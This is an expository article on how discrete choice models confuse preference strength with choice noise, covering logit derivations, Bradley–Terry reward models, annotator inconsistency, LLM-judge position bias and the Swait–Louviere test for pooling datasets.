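# How choice noise is confused with preference strength across raters and datasets

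## Why choices reveal only preference strength times consistency

People's choices depend on how strongly they prefer one option to another and how consistently they act on that preference. Researchers estimate preferences by fitting statistical models to records of choices. Transport economists do this with trips by car, train and plane, sociologists with yes-or-no outcomes such as going to university, and AI developers with people's ratings of a language model's answers. In all these fields, the models recover only the strength of a preference multiplied by the consistency of the person choosing. A careless rater with strong preferences can therefore produce the same record as a careful rater with weak ones, and collecting more choices cannot separate strength from consistency.

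### One rater, two answers

Suppose a rater reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks the better one. A random utility model gives each answer a utility, u_A or u_B, which is a number that represents how much the rater prefers it. The difference u_A − u_B is called the gap. Real raters sometimes pick B even when the gap is positive, so the model adds a random error to each utility, ε_A and ε_B. The errors cover everything that affects the choice but isn't in the model, such as a lapse of attention or a feature of the answer that nobody recorded. The rater then picks the answer with the higher sum of utility and error.

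The economist McFadden (1972) did early work on models of this family in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* and later won a Nobel prize for his work on analyzing such choices. Croissant (2020), in *mlogit*, a guide to the software package of that name, calls random utility models the reference approach in economics for choices among mutually exclusive options.

The rater picks A when u_A + ε_A is larger than u_B + ε_B, or equivalently, when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than the gap u_A − u_B. The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference between two random errors is smaller than a fixed number, and calculating it requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

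The logit model assumes that the errors are independent and that each follows an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, so an error falls below a value z with probability exp(−e^(−μz)). The scale μ, a positive number, sets how tightly the errors cluster. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives the variance of each error as π²/(6μ²), which is about 1.64 at μ = 1 and four times as much, 6.58, at μ = 0.5. A higher scale means less noise and a more consistent rater.

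The choice probability follows in three steps:

1. Hold ε_A fixed at some value t. The rater picks A if ε_B falls below the gap plus t, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−μ(gap + t))).
2. Average this probability over all the values t could take, weighting each by its density, μe^(−μt) · exp(−e^(−μt)).
3. Substitute s = e^(−μt). The average becomes the integral, from zero to infinity, of exp(−s(1 + e^(−μ·gap))) over s, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−μ·gap)).

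This gives the logit formula for two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(u_A − u_B))) = σ(μ(u_A − u_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap u_A − u_B of zero gives 50%. The odds of choosing A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and their logarithm is μ(u_A − u_B). The scale μ and the gap enter the formula only as a product.

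With more than two options, μ still multiplies every utility. Bierlaire's derivation uses the fact that if several totals follow the extreme value distribution with the same μ, so does the largest of them. We can therefore treat the best of the alternatives to option i as a single option and reuse the two-option result. The probability of choosing option i is then e^(μu_i) divided by the sum of e^(μu_j) over all the options.

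As μ approaches zero, Bierlaire notes, the errors outweigh the utilities and the model assigns every option the same probability. As μ grows without limit, the person always chooses the option with the highest utility, and chooses at random only when options are exactly tied for highest.

Probit, the main alternative to logit, assumes normally distributed errors. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, with some standard deviation s, so the probability of choosing A is Φ((u_A − u_B)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Consistency is 1/s, and it multiplies the utility gap u_A − u_B, so choices reveal only the product of the two, as in logit. Unlike basic logit, probit can handle errors that are correlated across options, but with many options its probabilities have no simple formula and a computer has to approximate them.

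### Two raters with the same record

Take three raters who all prefer A to B.

| Rater | Gap | Scale μ | Error variance per option | μ × gap | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 6.58 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1.64 | 2 | 88.1% |

The first rater strongly prefers A to B but chooses erratically. The second prefers A half as strongly but is twice as consistent. In 1,000 independent comparisons, each would pick A about 731 times. The third rater has the first's strong preference and the second's consistency, and would pick A about 881 times.

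An analyst who sees only the choices can't tell the first rater from the second. Collecting more comparisons will pin down the figure of 73.1% as precisely as anyone likes, and with it the product of 1, but a product of 1 is compatible with any gap at all, given a suitable μ. Bringing in more answers doesn't help either. Multiply every utility by some positive number c and divide μ by c, and each product stays where it was:

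(μ/c) × (c·u_A − c·u_B) = μ(u_A − u_B)

If the scale is doubled and every gap is halved, the choice probability for every pair of answers is unchanged. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity when an unlimited supply of such data would determine its value. Choices identify the product of scale and gap, but neither factor alone.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, trace this to the fact that utility has no standard unit comparable to the metre for length. They rescale each person's utility so that the errors have a standard size. This multiplies all of the person's preference weights by the same factor, which is smaller when the original errors are larger. Preference weights are the coefficients that express how much each attribute of an option counts towards its utility, such as the price and duration of a trip, or the accuracy and length of an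 answer. An erratic person therefore gets smaller estimated weights than a consistent person, even if they care about the same things to the same degree.

### What "μ = 1" means

The data can't determine μ, so software fixes it by convention, nearly always at 1. This normalisation is easy to misread as a finding. According to Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, saying that scale has been set to 1 is just another way of saying that only the product is estimated. A coefficient that the software prints as a preference weight w is really μw. Notation varies a lot in this literature. Hess and Rose write α for μ, while Croissant's scale parameter is 1/μ, so it increases with noise.

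In the example above, the first and third raters both have a gap of 2 between A and B, but the first acts on it less reliably, so the software would report a gap of 1 for the first and 2 for the third. A reader who took these numbers at face value would conclude that the third rater cares twice as much about the difference. More generally, Hess and Rose point out that two sets of estimated parameters could differ because of different preferences, different error variances, or both.

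Logit and probit also fix the error variance at different values. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, explains that probit sets it to 1 while logit sets it to π²/3, or about 3.29. The logit value is the variance of the difference between two options' errors, so it is twice the 1.64 that each option has at μ = 1. Logit coefficients are therefore larger than probit coefficients from the same data, even though the underlying preferences are the same.

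These models also need a convention for the zero point, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged. Heiss, writing on nested logit models, lists this alongside the missing unit as a reason why analysts must normalise random utility models. The arbitrary zero point does little harm, since analysts know to look only at differences, but the arbitrary unit causes more trouble because estimates from two models can look comparable when they aren't. The risk grows when a model lets error variance differ between people, because the analyst must then choose whose variance serves as the standard. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, use data from two choice experiments to show that reported parameters vary with such arbitrary decisions.

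Bierlaire warns that a parameter such as μ still exists when the data fail to identify it, and that this matters most when someone applies a fitted model in a particular setting. For example, Croissant fits a logit model to travellers' choices between car, train and plane in the corridor between Ontario and Quebec, then predicts what would happen if train journeys took 20% less time. The train's predicted share rises from 16.7% to 26.4%, while the car's falls from 45.8% to 40.4% and the plane's from 37.5% to 33.2%. He doesn't have to separate preference from consistency to make this forecast, because the probabilities depend only on their product. But the forecast does assume that travellers will go on choosing as consistently as they did when the data were gathered. If, say, the new timetable confused them, the true μ would drop and their choices would be less sensitive to every attribute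 in the model, including journey time.

### What survives within one dataset

A good deal of useful information does come through, provided that one value of μ applies to the whole dataset. Scale is always positive, so it can't turn a liking into a dislike, and the signs of the weights are safe. It multiplies all utilities alike, so the ranking of the options is safe too. And any ratio is safe, because μ appears above and below the line:

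(μ × w_time) / (μ × w_cost) = w_time / w_cost

Economists use the ratio of two weights, which doesn't depend on how consistently people choose, to calculate willingness to pay, the amount of money a person would give up for a small improvement in some attribute. In Croissant's example, an hour of travel time has a weight of 1.5 and a dollar of cost has a weight of 0.05, so an hour is worth 30 dollars. If the same people had chosen half as consistently, the estimates would have been 0.75 and 0.025, and an hour would still be worth 30 dollars. As he says, the weights have no direct interpretation, but their ratio can be read in dollars per hour.

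The Canadian data work the same way. The estimated coefficient is −0.0140 for a minute in the car and −0.0285 for a dollar of cost. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 60 gives a value of about $29.50 for an hour in the car. The same calculation gives roughly $23 for the train and $37 for the plane. If every traveller in the sample had been twice as consistent, all the coefficients would have doubled, but these three dollar values would not have changed.

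Ratios of gaps can still be recovered for the same reason. If the log-odds of A over B are 1 and the log-odds of C over D are 2, a rater with a constant μ has twice as large a gap on the second pair, whatever that μ is. But if the rater found the second pair easier to judge and made smaller errors on it, μ would not be constant, and the two gaps could be equal. Ratios of weights can also be compared between datasets that each have their own constant μ, and the tests for merging datasets depend on this.

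### Why linear regression escapes the problem

Ordinary linear regression avoids this problem because its outcome is measured in units of its own. Suppose the rater scored each answer in points instead of picking a winner. If the rater's scores for the same answer varied by ten points, the noise would be directly visible, and an analyst could estimate its size from the scatter around the regression line. From a choice of A, the analyst can learn only that A's total was higher, not how much higher. Williams, drawing on a standard textbook, states that linear regression can estimate the variance of the errors because the analyst observes the outcome, whereas a model of yes-or-no outcomes has to assume that variance because the quantity underneath the yes or no is hidden.

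Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* that a logistic regression, which is the logit model applied to yes-or-no outcomes, estimates a variable's effect divided by a factor that increases with the spread of the errors. A linear regression estimates the effect itself. She illustrates the difference with artificial data in which intelligence raises the chance of going to university, girls are much more likely to go than boys, and intelligence is unrelated to sex. The coefficient for intelligence is 0.80 when it is the only variable in the model, and rises to 0.99 when she adds sex. In a linear regression, adding a variable unrelated to intelligence would change that coefficient only by chance.

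The simulated students were the same in both models. The first model left the influence of sex in the error term, and when the second accounted for it, the error variance shrank and all the other coefficients rose. So μ describes a person's choices relative to a particular model, and a low μ shouldn't be read as carelessness without considering what the model omits. Hess and Train similarly observe that people whose choices depend mainly on factors outside the model look random to the researcher. Mood confirms that the direction of an effect and the relative size of effects within one model can still be trusted, as long as the omitted influences are unrelated to the included ones.

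### The Bradley–Terry model and ratings of AI answers

The formula for two options also arose separately in the study of contests. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) credit Zermelo with introducing it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry with formalising it in 1952. In its original form, each competitor i has a positive strength γ_i, and i beats j with probability γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). Writing each strength γ_i as e^(u_i) turns this into σ(u_i − u_j), the logit formula with μ = 1. A gap of 1 between u_i and u_j means that i is about 2.7 times as strong as j and has a 73.1% chance of winning.

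Fang and colleagues describe the utilities in this model as identifiable up to an additive constant, which analysts usually fix by making the utilities sum to zero or by setting one competitor's utility to zero. This is correct for the model only because its formula fixes the scale. Restoring μ to the formula makes the unit of utility as arbitrary as its zero point.

Choice data can show that the model is wrong. A set of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own choice probability, and the model must fit them all with n − 1 free parameters. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1, the model requires them to prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, a probability of 88.1%. Comparisons of A with C could contradict this, and a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would rule the model out. Even if the model fit every pair perfectly, μ would remain undetermined.

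AI developers use the model in two main ways. To rank language models, they treat each one as a competitor and each rater's preference between two answers as a match result. To train a language model on human feedback, they fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that serves as the utility. The probability that raters prefer one answer to another is then σ of the difference between the two rewards. Unlike a table of strengths, a reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

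The formula for reward models contains no μ either, so the fitted rewards equal preference strength multiplied by the raters' consistency. If one rater's choices lead to a reward gap of 1 between two answers, a second rater with the same preferences but half the μ would pick the better answer 62.2% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices would give a gap of 0.5.

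## What "noise" means and how it differs from weak preference

A low scale can have several causes. The rater may answer the same question differently on different days, or may care about something the analyst didn't record. Some answers may be lapses, given at random because the rater didn't read the question. When the data come from several people, those people may disagree. All of these pull the log-odds of a choice towards zero, as a weak preference does.

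### Four causes of low log-odds

Inconsistency on repeated questions comes closest to the everyday meaning of noise. Suppose a rater picks A with probability p = σ(μ × gap) and draws new errors each time the question comes up. The chance that two answers to the same question differ, or the flip rate, is then 2p(1 − p). A rater with μ × gap = 1 picks A 73.1% of the time and has a flip rate of 39%. With μ × gap = 2, the figures are 88.1% and 21%. Since p depends only on the product of the scale μ and the gap, so does the flip rate. Repeating a question can therefore measure how random the answers are, but it can't show whether large errors or a small gap caused the randomness.

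An unmeasured attribute can make a perfectly consistent rater look random. Imagine a rater who weighs accuracy and politeness in fixed proportions, and an analyst who records only accuracy. Among pairs of answers with the same difference in accuracy, the rater will pick the more accurate answer in some and the politer one in others. Probit gives the simplest formula. Let "gap" stand for the part of the utility difference that comes from accuracy, s for the standard deviation of the rater's momentary errors, and v for the standard deviation, across pairs, of the part that comes from politeness. If that last part varies normally and independently of the rest, then

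P(A) = Φ(gap / √(s² + v²))

With a gap of 1, a rater who makes momentary errors and ignores politeness (s = 1, v = 0) chooses A 84.1% of the time. A rater who makes no errors and cares about politeness (s = 0, v = 1) also chooses A 84.1% of the time, but never changes their answer to a particular pair. A rater who makes errors and cares about politeness (s = 1, v = 1) chooses A 76.0% of the time. Asking raters to concentrate would reduce s but not v, which shrinks only when the analyst records politeness.

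Lapses need a formula of their own. If a rater answers at random with probability e and otherwise follows the logit model, then

P(A) = (1 − e) × σ(μ × gap) + e/2

This probability can't rise above 1 − e/2, however large the gap. A low scale alone doesn't impose such a limit, because for any μ above zero, a large enough gap brings the probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

| Gap | μ = 1, no lapses | μ = 0.5, no lapses | μ = 1, 20% lapses |
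|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 90.0% |

At a gap of 4, the rater with the low scale and the rater who lapses would be very hard to tell apart. At a gap of 8, the low-scale rater errs about once in 55 answers and the lapsing rater once in ten. A low scale also preserves the ratios between gaps, whereas lapses make large gaps look nearly the same size. In the last column, gaps of 4 and 8 produce log-odds of 2.05 and 2.19. An analyst therefore needs some questions with an obvious answer to estimate a lapse rate.

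The same person can have both a limited scale and a tendency to lapse. *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018) estimates the two together in a model of choices between gambles. The model has a precision parameter and a lapse parameter ω, which keeps every probability between ω and 1 − ω. ω equals e/2 in the notation above.

Disagreement between people appears only when an analyst pools their answers. If each of N raters answers equally often and rater i chooses A with probability p_i, the pooled probability is the average, (p_1 + … + p_N)/N. This average can be near 50% even when every rater is quite certain.

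### Ten raters at 70%, or seven against three

In an uncertain group of ten raters, each might choose A 70% of the time, while in a divided group of ten, seven might always choose A and three always choose B. Over many answers, 70% favour A in both groups, so a model fitted to each group's pooled answers gives the same log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. One answer per rater can't reliably distinguish the groups, because the divided group always produces seven votes for A, and seven is also the most likely count from the uncertain group.

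A second round distinguishes the two groups if the analyst has recorded each rater's answers. Each uncertain rater has a 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, chance of changing their answer, so about four of the ten would change, compared with none in the divided group. The chance that all ten uncertain raters repeat their first answers is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

Real groups fall somewhere in between, and the flip rate shows roughly where. Write p̄ for the pooled share choosing A and f for the average flip rate. If repeated answers are independent, the variance of the raters' individual probabilities is

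p̄(1 − p̄) − f/2

For p̄ = 0.7, a flip rate of 42% gives a variance of zero, meaning the raters are all alike, and a flip rate of zero gives the maximum variance of 0.21. A flip rate of 20% gives a variance of 0.11, or a standard deviation of 0.33, so a group like that has a good deal of real disagreement as well as some inconsistency. Raters who remember their earlier answers will flip less often, and the formula will overstate the disagreement.

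However, repeating a pair does not reveal apparent noise caused by attributes the analyst hasn't measured, because those attributes stay the same each time. If politeness is unmeasured, a rater who cares about it will give the same answer whenever a pair is repeated, but their choices across different pairs will look random to the analyst.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

In most preference datasets, no one answers the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two that come close. In PRISM, people score a language model's replies from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is on the same scale. The researchers took pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240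 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). These rates are based on score differences, so they don't convert directly into flip rates for pairwise choices.

The overall PRISM inconsistency rate of 19.9% is hard to reconcile with another figure that Ghafouri and colleagues also report, that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. In their robustness check of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent, so the 19.9% and 56.4% figures seem to come from different sets of pairs. In PluriHarms, the median annotator's rate of 36.7% is close to the overall rate. But the comparison there uses only seven pairs of prompts, and four of these differ in ways that should change the score, such as the age of a child whom someone wants to manipulate.

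The other three pairs are a cleaner test because each makes the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% of comparisons for the reactor prompts, but in only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

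Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", a survey-research term for answers people give when they have no opinion. One annotator, for instance, scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person, for example, gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

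This sorting depends on the researchers' judgement of which content people could plausibly have preferences about, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content were classed as non-attitudes. It also covers only the contradictions, so it can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotators in general. The matching didn't account for the earlier conversation either. A greeting that follows a frustrating exchange may deserve a lower score, in which case the swing would reflect an unmeasured attribute.

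### Flips on close pairs and on distant pairs

AI judges are language models that pick the better of two texts. Developers apply a similar consistency test to them by swapping the order of the texts and checking whether the verdict changes. Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that the overall rate of such flips is a poor guide to a judge's quality, because most flips occur on pairs where they hardly matter.

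Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by the gap. When two texts are nearly equal, the model gives both verdicts about the same probability, so even a good judge can be expected to flip. When the texts are far apart, the model strongly predicts one verdict, so a flip is evidence of a fault. The lapse formula leads to a similar conclusion. At μ = 1 and a gap of 4, a judge without lapses would flip on 3.5% of independent repeats, while a judge that lapsed 20% of the time would flip on about 20%. At a gap of zero, both would flip half the time.

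Brocai and Becker first simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges that erred mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. The researchers then tested six language models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the model reproduced the human ranking. For the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that with only twelve points from two educational datasets, they could have missed moderate effects.

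The most extreme case was a small model, Gemma-3-4B. On the readability texts, it kept its verdict after a swap only 22% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking was about as accurate (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking). Whenever its verdict changed, it had picked whichever text came first both times. Coming first gave a text a fixed advantage, unlike ordinary random error, and decided the outcome whenever the gap between the texts was smaller than this advantage. Showing each pair in both orders turns these verdicts into ties, so the ranking depends on the pairs with larger gaps.

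A flip on a distant pair may reflect a weak preference in the judge rather than a lapse, even where people have a strong preference. Brocai and Becker measure distance by the human ranking, and they suspect that some pairs people place far apart are close together for the judge.

### When noise passes for a different preference

Random answers don't always cancel out. If a questionnaire's options are lopsided, random answers push the results in one direction, and people who give more of them will appear to have different preferences from everyone else. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that this was behind a well-known finding in experimental economics, that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more averse to risk. They describe their design in a working paper with the same title.

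Participants were given two lists of ten choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. Each gamble was a coin toss between two sums in Danish crowns. In the first list, the safe gamble always paid 30 or 50 crowns, while the risky one paid 5 or 60 in the top row and 5 or 220 in the bottom row. Someone who cares only about the average payout would choose the safe gamble in the first two rows and the risky one in the other eight. In the second list, which used different sums, the same person would choose the safe gamble five times.

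The number of safe choices serves as the measure of risk aversion. Suppose a person's preferences call for k safe choices out of ten, and the person lapses with probability e in each row. The expected number is then

k(1 − e/2) + (10 − k)e/2 = k + (5 − k)e

So lapses pull the count towards five. In the first list, someone with k = 2 makes 2 + 3e safe choices on average and looks more cautious than they are. In the second list, a moderately cautious person might have k = 7, make 7 − 2e safe choices on average, and look bolder than they are. If people with lower test scores lapse more often, they should appear more risk-averse than other people in the first list and less risk-averse in the second, even if their preferences are the same.

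Andersson and colleagues recruited from a random sample of Danish adults. In 2008, 2,334 people completed the first experiment, which included a test with 20 visual puzzles, and 1,396 of them completed the second a year later. After the researchers dropped those who had always picked the same side, puzzle scores and safe choices had a correlation of −0.073 in the first list and +0.114 in the second, both statistically significant. The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who remained in both samples (−0.120 and +0.084), so differences between the samples can't explain the reversal. The correlations are small, but risk aversion can't both fall and rise with cognitive ability in the same people.

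The researchers also fitted a model to the two lists together, with one parameter for risk aversion and another, τ, for noise, which works like 1/μ. When only risk aversion could vary with puzzle scores, higher scores went with lower risk aversion (coefficient −0.008, standard error 0.005). When noise could vary too, this coefficient shrank to −0.004 and was no longer significant, while higher scores clearly went with less noise. The coefficient changed by about one standard error, so the reversal between the lists is the stronger evidence.

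Noise can hide a relationship as well as create one. In the same model, age had no significant link with risk aversion until the researchers allowed older people's choices to be noisier. Older people then turned out to be slightly less risk-averse. The links with personality traits such as agreeableness and openness hardly changed.

Other studies report broadly similar results. *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking* links lower ability to noisy, inconsistent choices and finds no systematic effect on risk preferences. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, reports a weaker relationship overall than some earlier studies suggested, and none in gambles that involve losses. It doesn't rule out a relationship in gambles where people can only gain.

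The same arithmetic may affect ratings of harm. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness, but lapses alone could make noisy annotators look lenient and may account for part of the 13 points. Random scores from 0 to 100 average about 50, so an annotator who considers a prompt an 80 and lapses a fifth of the time will average 74. Nine of the fourteen prompts in the seven pairs had average scores above 50, the range in which lapses tend to lower scores.

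### Are "noisier" and "weaker" different claims?

The two raters described earlier both choose A 73.1% of the time, but one has a gap of 2 and a scale of 0.5, while the other has a gap of 1 and a scale of 1. Those who think this difference is real argue that the two could respond differently to more time, better information or a bonus for careful work. If the first, more erratic rater's scale rose to 1, that rater would choose A 88.1% of the time. The second rater was already careful and might stay at 73.1%.

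The difference can also matter for policy. Andersson and colleagues give the example of people with low cognitive ability, who are less likely to own shares. If they dislike risk, a campaign to make them invest would work against their preferences. If they avoid shares by mistake, financial education or more transparent products could leave them better off.

The opposing view defines preference strength as choice frequency. Choices never separate the gap from the scale, so a "true" gap explains nothing about the choices beyond what the frequencies already show. On this view, a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct as they answer, when the variation arises because legitimate considerations carry more weight on some occasions than on others. A defender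 can also question the test with time and stakes, because an extra hour of thought may bring up new considerations. The 88.1% would then measure a new preference, not the old one with the errors removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that frequencies mix weak preferences with answers from people who have no preference and answers that depend on wording or order. A rater who always picks whichever answer comes first will choose A half the time if the order is random, just like someone who is indifferent. Richer models could account for some of this, for instance by adding an order effect or a reliability parameter for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that the different kinds of answer need different treatment. Developers should discard or downweight answers that carry no information, and write a better question when answers depend on the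 wording. The researchers say it is still an open question whether acting on this would produce better reward models.

The Danish experiment provides the stronger reply. If we define a person's risk preference as the number of safe choices they make, then people with high puzzle scores are bolder than others on one list and more cautious on the other, and we have no explanation for the reversal. Differences in noise account for both results and would help predict choices on a third list. The distinction therefore has some use even for someone who cares only about choices, as long as the choices come from more than one setting.

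However, the experiment could separate noise from risk aversion only because risk aversion determines the row at which a person should switch, and noise doesn't change that row. When a rater compares two AI answers, nothing similar marks the size of the gap between them. A noisier rater and one with weaker preferences are still predicted to respond differently to time and incentives, but choices made under one fixed set of conditions can't show which kind a rater is. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting choices under those same conditions.

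## The Swait–Louviere test for pooling choice datasets

Scale can't be estimated from a single set of choices, but the ratio of two sets' scales, μ_2/μ_1, can be if the people in both have the same preference weights w. Separate models of the two datasets estimate the coefficients μ_1·w and μ_2·w, and dividing any coefficient in the second by its counterpart in the first gives the ratio. Swait and Louviere built a two-stage test on this in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). The first stage checks whether the two sets of coefficients agree apart from a common factor, and the second checks whether that factor differs from 1.

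### Joining survey choices with market choices

Transport and marketing researchers needed such a test because they wanted to combine market data, which record what people actually bought or how they travelled, with survey data, which record what people say they would choose among options designed by a researcher. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, explain why it helps to use both. Price and size tend to rise together in the car market, so it's hard to separate their effects, and market data don't cover cars that don't exist yet. A survey can offer a cheap electric car with a 500-mile range, but respondents don't have to pay for it and may choose differently when they have to.

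Helveston and colleagues credit Morikawa with proposing the pooled model in 1989. It gives both datasets the same weights for the attributes they share but lets their scales differ. Scales are likely to differ between real purchases and survey answers. Car buyers respond to styling, which analysts usually leave out because it's hard to quantify, so its influence ends up in the error term. Survey respondents see only the listed attributes, but they may answer less carefully than people spending real money.

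Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach*, define a factor θ whose square is the error variance in the first dataset divided by the error variance in the second. Multiplying every utility in the second dataset by θ gives both datasets the same error variance, so θ is the relative scale μ_2/μ_1. But θ multiplies the weights, which are also unknown, so utility is no longer the simple weighted sum that ordinary logit software requires. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) estimated the weights and θ together by maximising the joint likelihood of both datasets.

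A grid search can also estimate the relative scale, using ordinary software. The analyst picks a trial value, say 0.5, and multiplies every attribute value in the second dataset by it. This has the same effect as halving the weights, because 0.5 × (w·x) = w × (0.5·x). The analyst then stacks the two datasets, fits one logit model, records how well it fits, and repeats the process with other trial values. The value with the best fit is the estimate. The standard errors from the best-fitting model are too small, however, because the software treats the relative scale as known.

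Another method uses the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups called nests and gives each nest a parameter that can serve as a relative scale. *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit* (Hensher and Louviere) describes how Bradley and Daly used such nests to pool survey and market choices. *Combining RP and SP data* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2007) calls this the nested logit "trick", examines the biases it can cause, and contrasts it with a more flexible model that accounts for several choices coming from the same person.

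The test soon became part of wider research on combining choice data. Hensher, Louviere and Swait's *Combining Sources of Preference Data* discusses how to test whether survey and market choices arise from the same underlying process. The same method applies to any two choice datasets with attributes in common, such as those from two surveys or two groups of respondents.

### How the test works

The test compares log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to all the recorded choices together. For choice data it is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. Forcing parameters to be equal can't improve the fit, so the analyst has to judge whether it worsens the fit by more than chance would. If the parameters really are equal and the samples are large, twice the loss in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees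 of freedom equal to the number of restrictions.

Let K be the number of weights that the two datasets share. The test then has five steps:

1. Fit each dataset alone and note the log-likelihoods, L1 and L2.
2. Fit both datasets together with common weights and a free relative scale, and note the log-likelihood, Lμ.
3. Compare −2[Lμ − (L1 + L2)] with chi-squared on K − 1 degrees of freedom. If it exceeds the critical value, reject common weights and stop.
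4. Otherwise, fit both datasets with common weights and equal scale, and note the log-likelihood, Lp.
5. Compare −2[Lp − Lμ] with chi-squared on one degree of freedom. If it exceeds the critical value, reject equal scale.

The two separate models have K coefficients each, or 2K in total. The joint model has K common weights and one relative scale, or K + 1 parameters. It therefore imposes 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 restrictions, which is the number of degrees of freedom for comparing it with the separate models. It's easy to use K + 1 by mistake, but that is the number of parameters in the joint model. Setting the relative scale to 1 removes one more parameter, so the test in step 5 has one degree of freedom.

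A simulation by Helveston and colleagues supports this count. They generated survey and market choices that depended on price and one other attribute, so K = 2 and the formula gives one degree of freedom. When the true weights were the same in both datasets, a test at the 10% level rejected common weights in 11% of 1,000 simulations. With K + 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, the critical value would have been 6.25 instead of 2.71, and the test would have rejected only about 1% of the time.

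### An invented example

Suppose two groups of raters each compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and the analyst records five attributes of each answer (K = 5). The models fit as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| First group alone | 5 | L1 = −500 |
| Second group alone | 5 | L2 = −620 |
| Both, common weights, free relative scale | 6 | Lμ = −1123 |
| Both, common weights, equal scale | 5 | Lp = −1135 |

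The separate models have a combined log-likelihood of −1120. Imposing common weights lowers it by 3, so the first statistic is twice that, or 6. This is below the 5% critical value of 9.49 on four degrees of freedom, and a statistic at least this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so the analyst doesn't reject common weights.

Imposing equal scale lowers the log-likelihood by another 12, so the second statistic is 24. This exceeds the critical value of 3.84 on one degree of freedom, so the analyst rejects equal scale. If the scales were equal, a statistic this large would occur only about once in a million tests. If the best-fitting relative scale is 0.65, the second group's choices respond about two-thirds as strongly to every attribute as the first group's.

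An analyst who skipped the middle model and compared the separate fits with the fully pooled one would get a statistic of 30 on five degrees of freedom, far above the critical value of 11.07. This result shows that the two sets of coefficients differ, but it doesn't show that the groups value different things, because most of the 30 comes from the difference in scale.

In this test, "common weights" means only that the groups have the same relative weights. The test can detect that one group cares more about accuracy relative to politeness than the other does, but it can't distinguish a group that cares 35% less about everything from one whose scale is 35% lower. Calling the ratio of 0.65 a difference in consistency therefore assumes that groups with the same relative weights also have the same absolute weights. This doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants to pool the data and estimate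 trade-offs, because the free relative scale corrects for either difference.

### Plotting one set of coefficients against the other

The analyst can make the same comparison by plotting one point for each attribute, with the first dataset's coefficient on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If the weights agree, the point for attribute k lies at (μ_1·w_k, μ_2·w_k), apart from sampling error. All the points then fall near a straight line through the origin with slope μ_2/μ_1, which is 1 when the scales are equal.

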